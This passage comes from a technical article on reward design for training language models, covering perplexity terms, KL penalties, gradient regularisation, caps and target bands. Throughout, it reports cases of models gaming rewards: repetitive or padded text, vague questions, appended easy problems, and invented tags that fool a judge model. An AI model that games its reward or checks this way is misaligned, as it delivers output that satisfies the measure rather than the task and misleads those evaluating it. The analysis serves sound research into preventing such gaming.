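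| Version | Time in seconds | Length relative to original | Speed-up adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 174.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Newsela | 163.3 | 1.08 | 1.15 |
| Keep it Simple | 142.6 | 0.87 | 1.06 |

People finished 18 percent sooner with the model's versions than with the originals, partly because the model's versions were shorter. After adjusting for length, the advantage was 6 percent for the model's versions and 15 percent for the human simplifications.

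This is much better evidence than a readability grade, since participants had to understand the text to finish. But it doesn't test the fluency score directly, because nobody read the fragments from the model trained without that score.

Some of the full model's output was also wrong in ways that its fluency score doesn't measure. Where an article said that 54 library camps "were held virtually", the model wrote that they "were held mostly". A model trained directly on Newsela's simplifications made the same mistake, so the reward may not have caused the error, but it didn't prevent it.

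### Training on perplexity alone

Two older experiments on question generation separate the effect of a perplexity reward from that of other rewards. Yuan and colleagues trained versions of their model to lower perplexity, to write questions that an automatic system could answer more easily, or to do both. The answer score, out of 100, measures how well that system recovered the intended answer.

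| Training | Answer score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.3 | 175.7 |
| Perplexity reward | 61.1 | 155.6 |
| Answer reward | 74.2 | 300.9 |
| Both | 70.2 | 183.1 |
| Human-written questions | 70.5 | 87.7 |

Training on the answer reward alone produced strangely worded questions, often with "what" at the end. Adding the perplexity reward removed most of the rise in perplexity and kept a little over half of the improvement in answers.

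Rewarding low perplexity alone led to vague questions, such as "what is an example of a theory that can be solved in theory?" That question had a perplexity of only 38, but the system couldn't recover the intended answer from it. Vague questions can have low perplexity because they use common words in common patterns and leave out the rarer names and terms from the passage that a specific question needs.

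Yuan and colleagues did not yet have human ratings. In *Exploring Question-Specific Rewards for Generating Deep Questions* (2020), Xie, Pan and colleagues collected human ratings of questions about 200 sets of documents. They compared a negative-perplexity reward with a relevance reward from a classifier trained to tell real questions from ones that had the wrong names or came from the wrong document.

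| Reward | Human fluency rating (1 to 5) | Unreadable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 11.8% |
| Negative perplexity | 4.07 | 10.7% |
| Relevance | 4.24 | 4.4% |

The relevance reward improved fluency more than the perplexity-based reward did. Many of the worst questions contained names that made no sense in context. The relevance classifier could check those names against the document, while the perplexity score used only the question.

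Xie and colleagues also found two outputs that ask when someone was born and then wrongly repeat the person's name after the question mark. The one about Dan Smith got a high fluency reward despite this obvious error, while the one about the film director Kenji Mizoguchi got a low reward. The researchers attribute the difference to the language model's low probabilities for rare names.

Both studies used networks that are tiny compared with current models, and today's models rarely write such questions. The scoring problem has outlasted them.

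### Predictable text and good text

Language models find loops easy to predict. Suppose a 20-token sentence has a perplexity of 20, and once it has appeared, the scoring model gives each token of any further copy a probability of 0.9. Repetition then has this effect:

| Copies of the sentence | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.5 |

A newer scoring model doesn't necessarily fix this. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) measures perplexity with OLMo2-13B, which is far larger than GPT-2. Among its examples, a repetitive text and a well-formed text with very simple vocabulary and structure had the lowest perplexity. Another well-formed text, in which "carrot" unexpectedly describes a sound, had the highest.

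*UNIFUSION* (2026) reports similar figures for diffusion language models, which fill in a passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. One older model had a perplexity of 60 because its output had collapsed into repetition, while the study's own small model produced more varied text and had a perplexity of 98. Another model's output looked like noise and had a perplexity of 494, so perplexity did detect the opposite kind of failure.

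A perplexity term also can't detect a model that gives everyone the same fluent answer, because it scores each text separately. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) proves that even if a developer also requires a minimum average variety of words within each text, a model can reach the best possible perplexity by producing only two documents over and over.

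Dull writing is harder to notice than a loop, and perplexity favours it too. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) compared personal narratives with versions rewritten by three AI systems, using GPT-2 to score them:

| Text | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Human originals | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrites | 21.8 |
| Claude Sonnet rewrites | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 rewrites | 17.7 |

A reward for low perplexity would rank these in the wrong order for anyone who wants a model to write more like the human authors. If the rest of the reward is a target profile of averages measured on human prose, the perplexity term works against it by rewarding text that is more predictable than human writing.

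Padding text with predictable tokens lowers its perplexity because perplexity is based on an average over tokens. The four-token example in the first section had a perplexity of 10. Adding four filler tokens with a probability of 0.9 each reduces it to 3.3, although the original words are no easier to predict. If the reward used the total log probability instead of the average, every extra token would lower the reward, and the model would gain by writing less.

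*Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) demonstrates the padding effect by prompting a model to rewrite correct answers to be as repetitive and redundant as possible. The rewritten answers had lower perplexity than GPT-4's ordinary answers. Yoon and colleagues' bonus for probable text, described in the previous section, had the same weakness.

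The first token adds to the problem because a model has little basis for predicting it. If its probability is 0.001, it doubles the perplexity of a ten-token text but raises that of a 100-token text by only 7 percent. *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore starts the calculation at the second token. This removes one unintended advantage of longer texts, but filler later in the text still lowers perplexity.

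Some developers combine perplexity with a measure of variety. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) squares the share of two-word sequences that are distinct and divides the result by the logarithm of perplexity. Text that repeats the same phrases then loses more from its lack of variety than it gains from being predictable. But this formula doesn't catch padding that uses new words, and it still lowers the score of text with unusual vocabulary.

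### A band instead of a minimum

A reward can penalise text with perplexity outside a set band, whether the text is too surprising or too predictable. The ceiling in Keep it Simple is a weaker version of this, which stops rewarding extra predictability but doesn't penalise it.

ContextBench sets a desired cross-entropy range of 3 to 9 for its passages. If the measurements use natural logarithms, that is a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100. The lower limit would exclude most repetitive loops, but the upper limit would allow very strange text. Setting a narrower range requires scoring good human writing of the same kind with the same model, because perplexities from different models aren't comparable.

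A perplexity band also constrains only an average over tokens. Suppose half the tokens in a text belong to a loop and have a probability of 0.9, and the other half are odd words with a probability of about 1 in 360. The perplexity is 20, close to the figure for the human narratives. A model could learn to stay within the band by mixing very predictable and very surprising tokens. The range in ContextBench is a standard for its passages and doesn't show what happens when a model trains against a band.

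### A masked language model as scorer

An ordinary language model scores each word using only the words before it. A masked language model also uses the words after it, which makes it better suited to scoring a finished sentence. *Efficient Unsupervised Sentence Compression by Fine-tuning Transformers with Reinforcement Learning* (Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and Ifrim, 2022) used a masked language model to train a model that shortens sentences by deleting words.

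Their fluency score was the average logit of the words that remained. A logit is the raw score a model gives a word before converting its scores to probabilities. To save time, they left each word visible while scoring it instead of hiding it first. The total reward was the average of this score, similarity to the original, and closeness to a target length.

On 280 examples, compressions made with the masked model matched the reference words with an F-score of 0.565, compared with 0.546 for an ordinary model of the same size. The difference and the test are both small, and the F-score measures overlap with the references rather than fluency.

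The model in this study also showed signs of gaming the reward. When it tried only one or a few candidates per sentence, it tended to settle on keeping the opening words and deleting the rest. The start of a good sentence is usually grammatical, close in meaning to the whole and easy to cut to the right length. Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues reduced this by sampling 100 candidates and learning from the one with the highest reward.

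Gholipour Ghalandari and colleagues then compared the trained model with a search program that tried up to 2,000 changes to each sentence. The search earned higher rewards on the measures it optimised, but its results were usually no better. On one test set its F-score was 0.637, against 0.711 for the trained model, though the search did better on another. The masked scorer didn't prevent the search from repeating "israel" in one compression: "katyusha rocket fired hit western galilee israel israel". The researchers suggest that the search program's strict length limit and a mismatch between the rewards and the evaluation may explain part of the gap.

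The trained model also made errors. It shortened a comparison of women's and men's attendance at arts events to a sentence that ends "and 33.1." The researchers estimated that about 6 percent of its outputs contained incorrectly split or merged words.

### Retraining the scorer

The discriminator in *Keep it Simple* changes during training, so a trick that works early may stop working later. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) directly compares fixed and changing scorers, although its reward wasn't perplexity. A model solved maths problems and earned reward for certainty, which measures how strongly a language model favours particular next tokens.

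With a frozen scorer, the model learned another form of padding after about 100 updates. It added a second problem, already solved, to the end of its answer, and this easy text raised the average certainty. When the scorer was the current version of the model, training remained stable and the padding didn't appear.

The result supports updating the scorer, but it may not carry over to a discriminator. A discriminator learns whatever separates the model's output from real articles, which could as easily be a harmless punctuation habit as a broken sentence. It also needs a steady supply of suitable human text. Keep it Simple had seven million news articles, which most developers of a style reward would not have.

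### How much weight should fluency get?

Few studies vary the weight of a perplexity term and report the effect. Zhou and Van de Cruys did so on a small scale in May 2026. They left the parameters of LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, unchanged. Instead, they trained a much smaller network to choose, from 13 settings, how strongly the prompt should influence LLaDA at each stage of writing.

They tried three ratios of task weight to fluency weight: 2 to 3, equal, and 3 to 2. More weight on the task improved control and raised perplexity. The best ratio depended on how hard the task was:

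| Task | Best ratio of task to fluency |
|---|---|
| Make a positive review negative | 2 to 3 |
| Include ten keywords | equal |
| Shorten a sentence to a target length | equal |
| Make a negative review positive | 3 to 2 |

Making a positive review negative succeeded at least 99.4 percent of the time at every ratio, so extra weight on fluency barely affected success. Making a negative review positive succeeded only 34.6 to 40.2 percent of the time and needed more pressure. A developer therefore can't assume that a weight chosen for one task suits another.

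The experiment probably understates the danger of gaming. The small network could adjust one setting but couldn't make LLaDA write new kinds of text. Zhou and Van de Cruys also measured fluency with GPT-2's perplexity, which was also part of the reward, and had no human ratings.

Their examples show why that matters. They compared several fixed schedules for the prompt's influence on the keyword task. With 30 writing steps, a schedule that reduced the influence over time had an average perplexity of 110.6, and one that increased it had 169.3. In the example they print, the first schedule's sentence contains "flooding flooding revealing flooding flooding flooding revealing flooding" and continues that way. The second schedule's sentence has a grammatical slip but is easy to read. One pair of sentences can't settle which schedule is better overall, but someone choosing the lower average perplexity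 would have picked the schedule that produced the repetition.

*Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection* (2026) varied the pressure for style instead of the weight on fluency. It adds word-sequence statistics from a collection of texts to a model's scores for the next token, without training. With statistics from *Don Quixote*, perplexity fell from 43.4 to 21.1 at a strength of 0.1, then rose above 1,500 at 0.8. With statistics from scientific papers, it was already above 6,000 at 0.15. A fluency weight that is large enough at one level of style pressure may be far too small at a slightly higher one.

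None of these experiments trains a current language model on a profile of text statistics while raising the perplexity weight in steps from zero, and none has people compare a minimum, a band and a retrained scorer under the same style reward. For now, developers have to find the right weight by trial and error, using a measure other than perplexity to judge the results.

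## Does keeping the model close to its starting point work better?

A KL penalty can preserve the variety of the starting model's writing, which a perplexity term can't do. But it doesn't correct the reward, so the model can still game the score if the penalty is weak or the reward has no upper limit. A strong penalty also blocks useful changes.

### From perplexity to KL divergence

KL divergence, the average gap between a text's log probability under the trained model and under the reference model, has two parts:

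KL divergence = average negative log probability under the reference model − entropy of the trained model

The first part measures how unpredictable the texts are under the reference model. It is similar to perplexity, but it sums over the tokens instead of averaging. Entropy is the average negative log probability that the trained model gives to its own texts. It is 0 for a model that always writes the same text, and it grows as the model spreads its probability over more texts.

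Suppose the reference model writes two good texts, each half the time. A model that writes only one of them has a cross-entropy of 0.69 and an entropy of 0, so the divergence, which is the first minus the second, is 0.69. If the model writes both texts equally often, the cross-entropy is still 0.69 but the entropy rises to 0.69, so the divergence is 0. A perplexity term contains only the cross-entropy, so it is the same in both cases.

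In practice, training programs usually apply the penalty token by token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, where β is the penalty's coefficient:

penalty for a token = β × (log probability under the trained model − log probability under the reference model)

The penalty is 1.10β for a token with a probability of 0.6 under the trained model and 0.2 under the reference model, and zero for a filler token with a probability of 0.9 under both. Padding a text with such filler therefore lowers its perplexity but does not reduce the penalty.

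Repetition still incurs only a small KL penalty. In the earlier example, the scoring model gave each token of a repeated sentence a probability of 0.9. If that model is the reference, a trained model that makes the repetition certain incurs a penalty of 0.105β per token, or 2.1β for another copy of a 20-token sentence. When β is small, a reward for length can easily exceed this penalty, which may be why Kim and Seo's length-only model repeated itself despite a KL penalty.

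### The best possible model under each term

With a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence. Without the entropy part, it would maximise the average of this quantity:

reward + β × log probability under the reference model

Average reward is highest when every text gets the top score, so a model trained on reward alone does best by writing the single top-scoring text every time, unless several tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this happens even if the reward perfectly captures what people want. A reader may have a favourite story but not want a model that writes only that story.

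With the full KL penalty, the best model has a different form:

best probability = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. If we solve the formula for the reward and substitute the result into the training objective, the objective becomes β × log Z minus β times the divergence between the trained model and this best model. The first term is fixed and the divergence is zero only when the two models are identical, so the objective is highest when they match. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence.

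The best-of-n example from the second section had plain text with a probability of 0.9 and a score of 0.6, well-matched text with 0.099 and 0.8, and fragments with 0.001 and 1.0. Their qualities were 5, 7 and 1. Treating each kind as a single text gives these results:

| β | Plain | Well matched | Fragments | Expected quality | Best output without the entropy part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% | 5.4 | always plain |
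| 0.1 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% | 5.7 | always plain |
| 0.05 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% | 4.9 | always well matched |
| 0.02 | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% | 1.0 | always fragments |

The KL penalty keeps a mixture of texts, while the term without entropy switches abruptly from one text to the next. The mixture isn't always better. At β = 0.05, the term without entropy selects the good text every time, while the KL penalty lets fragments rise to nearly a third of the output. But the term without entropy selects the good text only when β is between about 0.044 and 0.091, and a developer would have to find that range by trial.

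The formula multiplies each text's probability by a factor and never removes a text. Fragments score 0.2 more than well-matched text, so their odds relative to it rise by a factor of exp(0.2 ÷ β), which is about 7 at β = 0.1 and 55 at β = 0.05. How well the penalty works depends on how rare the broken text was at the start and how much extra reward it earns.

### Why a target for every text removes variation

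Even a KL penalty can't preserve variation that lowers the reward. Suppose a reference model's passages average 21 words per sentence, with a standard deviation of 4 between passages, and the target is 17. The reward for each passage is minus the square of its distance from 17, measured in standard deviations.

If the passage averages follow a normal distribution and β is 0.1, the best model's passages average 17.2 words per sentence, with a standard deviation of only 0.87 across passages. The overall average is nearly right, but almost every passage now has almost the same average sentence length. Human writers vary their sentence length from passage to passage, but a profile of their work records only the average.

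Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, set targets for the average over all of a model's texts instead. For example, a developer can require that every text is about sports and that half of the texts mention a woman. Among all the distributions that meet these targets, their method looks for the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model. It has this form:

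probability = reference probability × exp(λ₁ × feature₁ + λ₂ × feature₂ + …) ÷ Z

This is the earlier formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the reward divided by β. The developer chooses the averages, and a program finds the weights, λ. In the sentence-length example, λ is −0.25, so each extra word in a passage's average sentence multiplies that passage's probability by 0.78. The average falls from 21 to 17, but the standard deviation stays at 4.

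The method has three steps:

1. Sample many texts from the reference model and measure their features.
2. Weight each text by the exponential in the formula, and adjust λ until the weighted averages match the targets.
3. Train a model to imitate the resulting distribution. Each sampled text counts in proportion to its probability under the target distribution divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The newest model takes over the sampling whenever it is closer to the target.

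The average sentence length can be on target even when some passages are broken. If 80 percent of passages average 21 words per sentence and the other 20 percent consist of one-word sentences, the overall average is 17. Choosing the distribution closest to the original discourages this mixture. If one passage in a thousand originally consisted of one-word sentences, the mixture has a divergence of 0.88, compared with only 0.50 for shifting all the ordinary passages. But the closest distribution combines a little of both changes, so one-word sentences would fill about 4 percent of the passages instead of 0.1 percent. A developer would need another target to keep them rare.

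### What happened when Khalifa and colleagues trained models

Khalifa and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2. They first ran 17 experiments in which every text had to meet a requirement, such as containing "Paris" or getting a "very positive" label from a classifier. They compared their method with three kinds of reinforcement learning.

Training on the reward alone moved the model far from GPT-2 and produced phrases like "performance performance performance". A second version multiplied the reward by the text's probability under GPT-2, which is similar to adding a perplexity term. All 10,000 of its samples for the "very positive" label were the same sentence, "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" A third version, which used a KL penalty, produced that sentence 4,418 times and one other sentence 3,560 times, together about 80 percent of its output. The examples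 printed from the paper's own method each occurred once.

The collapse under the KL penalty is surprising because it should not happen at the theoretical optimum. With a yes-or-no reward, the formula multiplies the probability of every passing text by the same factor, so the relative frequencies of passing texts should not change. Khalifa and colleagues' method aims for the same relative frequencies and produced varied text, so training with the KL penalty probably never reached the optimum. On average, a slightly smaller share of their method's texts met the requirement than with the KL penalty, and that share was still rising when training stopped at 30,000 steps.

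They then used averages as targets for a version of GPT-2 that writes biographies. One run changed the share of women, and another changed the shares of four professional fields together.

| Share of biographies | Before | Target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7.4% | 50% | about 36% |
| Art | about 10% | 40% | 31.6% |
| Science | 1.5% | 40% | about 20% |
| Business | 10.9% | 10% | 10.2% |
| Sports | 19.5% | 10% | 11.9% |

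All five features moved in the right direction, but the large increases fell well short of their targets. All are yes-or-no labels. The method also accepts continuous values, so it could in principle match a profile of sentence lengths and comma rates, but these experiments don't test that.

### How much the penalty protected text in 2022

Ramamurthy and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, trained the smallest GPT-2 to continue film reviews, using a reward from a classifier that scored how positive the text was. The training program adjusted the penalty weight β to keep the divergence from the starting model near a chosen value. They also trained one version without the penalty. They measured variety as the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number of two-word sequences.

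| Target divergence | Sentiment score | Perplexity | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.489 | 32.2 | 0.294 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 0.297 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 0.286 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 0.278 |
| No penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 0.197 |

Without the penalty, the model inserted stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of the review. Even the weakest penalty prevented most of the damage, but it also removed about two-thirds of the gain in sentiment.

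People's ratings are consistent with these figures. Coherence averaged 3.60 before training, 3.46 after training with the penalty and 3.16 after training without it. The original human endings averaged 4.13. Three people rated each of 100 samples per model. Agreement between raters was low, but the difference between the two trained models was statistically significant.

How well the penalty works depends on its reference model. For a task that requires a sentence containing several given words, Ramamurthy and colleagues started from T5, another small model, which couldn't yet do the task. Training with the penalty produced repeated pieces of the input, even after they subtracted a point for copying. When they first trained T5 on human examples and used that version as the reference, the repetition disappeared. With the same ROUGE reward, BLEU was 0.087 starting from the original T5 and 0.338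 starting from the trained version. Training on the human examples alone gave 0.329, so reinforcement learning added only 0.009.

The KL penalty may also add little beyond what early stopping achieves. In the 2022 experiments described earlier, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength and compared models at the same divergence from the starting model. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, but not the score from the large reward model that stood in for true quality. Models trained with a stronger penalty followed the same curve of quality against divergence but ended at a smaller divergence.

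Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to training settings, and they tested it with only one size of model. If it holds more generally, choosing β amounts to choosing when to stop training, and either way a developer needs an independent measure of quality. They also caution that a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour substantially with little divergence from its starting point.

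### Large rewards at a small distance

A model can earn an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no divergence from the reference model and no improvement in true quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can happen when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

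Suppose the reward is a raw count of commas. An ordinary response has 20, but once in 100,000 responses the reference model gets stuck in a loop and produces 5,000. The trained model produces this loop in 1 percent of its responses and otherwise writes like the reference model.

- average number of commas: 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 5,000 = 69.8
- KL divergence: 0.01 × ln(0.01 ÷ 0.00001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) = 0.06, to two decimal places

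The reward has more than tripled with a divergence of 0.06, and 99 in 100 responses are unchanged. Under a profile score, where an ordinary response gets 0.8 and no response can exceed 1, the same change would add at most 0.002.

A stronger penalty wouldn't solve the problem. By the formula for the best model, β would have to be about 720 to keep the loop to 1 percent of responses. At that strength, ten extra commas make an ordinary response only 1.4 percent more probable, so the model would hardly learn to use more commas in normal text.

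GRPO reduces the danger by rescaling rewards within each group. In a group of sixteen, an outlier can get a weight of at most 3.87, no matter how many commas it has, but a looping output is still reinforced most strongly whenever it appears.

Text statistics differ greatly in how far they can go:

| Statistic | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | just above 0 | 1 |
| BLEU, ROUGE | 0 | 1 |
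| Flesch-Kincaid grade | −3.4 | no fixed limit |
| Mean sentence length | 1 word | no fixed limit |
| Commas per 100 words | 0 | no fixed limit, since commas can outnumber words |
| Word count | 0 | no fixed limit |

The direction of the reward therefore matters. The Flesch-Kincaid grade can't fall below −3.4, which limits what a model can gain when it is rewarded for a low grade. If it is rewarded for a high grade, it can add 390 grades by writing a single 1,000-word sentence, so dividing by length helps only when the resulting reward has an upper limit.

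Every program also limits the length of its responses, so no text statistic can grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues say that reward models are bounded too, and treat a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and follows the heavy-tailed pattern up to its limit. A limit of several thousand tokens still allows a long comma loop.

They found little sign of heavy tails in the two learned reward models they tested. They used a search program to look for strings of tokens with unusually high rewards. If a model produced the best string 1 percent of the time, its divergence would rise by 13.35 and its average reward by only 0.026. That string was extremely improbable, whereas language models can produce loops on their own.

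Kwa and colleagues also proved that weakening the KL penalty raises quality without bound if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice. With text statistics, errors clearly depend on quality, because fragments score well by lacking what makes a sentence useful. A bounded reward prevents the extreme case in their theorem about heavy-tailed errors, but not ordinary gaming. In the three-output example, no score exceeded 1, and fragments still took over at β = 0.02.

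### Does the direction of the divergence matter?

Recent studies reach different conclusions about which form of KL divergence to use. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's texts. Forward KL averages over the reference model's texts, so it penalises the trained model for no longer producing them. In the earlier example with two equally common texts, dropping one gives a penalty of 0.69 under reverse KL and an infinite penalty under forward KL.

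*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that models trained on problems with checkable answers settled on a single style of solution under reverse KL but kept several under forward KL. Forward KL keeps training the model on what it could already write, and the likelihood loss in Paulus and colleagues' mixed objective does something similar with human summaries. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), however, found that reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning, probably because forward KL kept more randomness than the task needed. Training with a style reward might benefit from the extra variety, but neither study tests this.

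Forward KL towards the reference model is easy to estimate because a program can sample from that model. Forward KL towards the best distribution under the reward is much harder to estimate because it requires samples from that distribution, which nobody can draw directly (*Beyond Mode Collapse*, 2026). Khalifa and colleagues' reweighting is one way to approximate those samples.

How much the usual penalty reduces success depends on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested six penalty strengths, with β from 0.001 to 0.3, on a model with 0.5 billion parameters. It compared the penalty with replay, which trains the model again on correct solutions found earlier. Success means solving a problem at least once in eight attempts.

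| Task | Method | Diversity | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
| MathIR | KL penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On PantryPlan, the starting model already had a diversity of 0.91, so staying close to it preserved useful diversity. On MathIR, the same penalty prevented most of the learning. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion through mathematical analysis: the penalty preserves diversity when the starting model is capable, though it somewhat reduces training accuracy, and it can obstruct learning when the starting model is weak.

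A current language model is an excellent reference for grammar and sense, but if the developer is using a style reward to change that model's habits, the penalty for moving away from it also discourages that change.

### Penalising steep rewards instead

Some developers have dropped the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (ICML 2026) that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo left it out when training with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability. The paper's alternative, gradient regularization, doesn't hold the model near its starting point.

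Their idea is that gaming often relies on narrow peaks in the reward. For example, a model judge may give a wrong answer full marks if it has a particular set of brackets, and a small change to the answer would lose those marks. Gradient regularisation steers training towards flatter regions, where small changes to the model make little difference to the reward:

objective = average proxy reward − γ × squared length of the reward's gradient

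The gradient measures how the average reward changes as each of the model's parameters changes, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The program calculates the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly in that direction, calculates the gradient again, and uses the difference to adjust the update. In one set-up, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which was a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent writing the responses.

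Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on school-level maths problems with a reward for correct answers and another for the required format. A rule checked correctness in one version, and a small language model judged it in the other. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved:

| Training | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
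| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

With no penalty, the models learned to game the judge with extra brackets and invented tags, and the larger one ended up solving almost nothing. A KL penalty prevented most of that damage. The rule was much harder to game, and with it the KL penalty didn't help and made the smaller model do worse. Gradient regularisation did best in all four columns.

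The format reward is the part most like a text statistic. Without a penalty, the smaller model learned the format very well but gave fewer correct answers. With gradient regularisation, it followed the format slightly less closely and solved more problems.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested models on general instructions, using GPT-4.1 Nano to compare each model's answers with reference answers. A model with 3 billion parameters had a win rate of 44.2 percent without a penalty, 52.8 percent with a KL penalty and 59.2 percent with gradient regularisation.

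A simpler change keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reference model with the current model at regular intervals. On a summarisation task, this raised one model's win rate, judged by a large reward model, from 62.2 to 78.1 percent. In theory, repeated resets have the same optimum as a weaker penalty, but in practice no weaker penalty performed as well. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to long training between resets, which lets the model settle in flatter regions. On general instructions, resets did no better than an ordinary KL penalty for two of the three model sizes.

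These results may not carry over to a profile of text statistics. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong, though they knew of no reward with that property. A profile of text statistics may have it. Shuffling the words of a passage leaves its profile score at exactly 1.00, so the reward is flat across the shuffled versions, nearly all of which are unreadable. Gradient regularisation might still discourage tricks that depend on one exact phrase, but penalising steepness does not favour readable word orders over unreadable ones.

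## Do targets, caps and inverse terms stop the overshoot?

Targets and caps can stop a model from pushing a statistic too far, because they remove the reward for going further. They don't make the statistic a better measure of quality, and a developer still has to choose the right target or cap. Inverse terms are less predictable, since their effect depends on what the developer inverts and how.

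### Four shapes of reward

Suppose human texts of a certain kind average 8 commas per 100 words. A developer could turn a text's comma rate into a score in at least four ways:

| Commas per 100 words | More is better | Cap | Target | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 40 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The "more is better" score is the comma rate divided by 8, and the cap limits that score to 1. The target score loses an eighth of a point for each comma away from 8. The band score gives full marks from 6 to 10 commas and falls at the same rate outside that range.

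If the reward rises with every comma, a text crammed with commas scores higher than any ordinary text. The cap removes that advantage, but a text with 40 commas still earns the full reward, so the rate can drift upwards if another part of the reward favours commas. The target and the band both penalise this drift. The band also does not penalise a text with 7 or 9 commas, so it preserves more of the variation in human writing than a single-value target like those in *Keep it Simple*.

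Li and colleagues set a target range for length when they trained models to write missing sections of scientific papers. Without a limit, models wrote sections up to two or three times as long as the originals, which tended to raise their scores. The researchers therefore gave full credit only between 88 and 115 percent of the original's length, with credit falling to zero over a further 20 percentage points on either side. For a 200-word abstract, that means full credit from 176 to 230 words and none below 136 or above 270. As a side effect, strong models spent much of their reasoning counting words.

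Some caps are gradual. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces a reward model's raw score with the probability that the reward model would prefer the response to a reference response. This probability can't exceed 1, and the paper attributes its stable training to that limit. A response that scores 2 points above the reference gets 0.88, and one that scores 6 points above gets 0.998, so the last 4 points add only about 0.12. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking also lists bounding the reward as a remedy for over-optimisation.

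GRPO can undo much of the benefit of a gradual cap, because it rescales rewards within each group. If four responses score 0.982, 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999, their weights are −1.63, 0, +0.74 and +0.89, so training still favours the most extreme response. With a hard cap at 0.98, all four would get the same reward and a weight of zero. A hard cap is therefore safer with GRPO than a curve that keeps rising slightly.

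### Reciprocals

The phrase "reward inverse" has no settled meaning. It can refer to a reciprocal, such as 1 divided by a distance, or to a reward with its sign reversed, which behaves very differently.

A simple reciprocal reward for matching a target is 1 ÷ (1 + d), where d is the distance from the target. Adding 1 prevents division by zero.

| Distance from target | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
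| 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.1 |

Reducing the distance from 9 to 4 adds 0.1 to the reward, while reducing it from 1 to 0 adds 0.5. The reward therefore grows fastest when a text is already close to the target. This is odd for a style reward, because human texts rarely match an average exactly and a text at distance 9 needs more correction than one at distance 1.

The same problem is worse when a developer uses the reciprocal of perplexity as a fluency term:

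| Perplexity | 1 ÷ perplexity | −ln(perplexity) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.0005 | −7.60 |
| 200 | 0.005 | −5.30 |
| 20 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | −2.30 |

Lowering perplexity from 2,000 to 20 might turn gibberish into ordinary prose, and it raises the reciprocal by 0.0495. Lowering it from 20 to 10 raises the reciprocal slightly more, by 0.05, though it may only make the prose duller. The natural logarithm of perplexity falls by 4.61 in the first case and 0.69 in the second.

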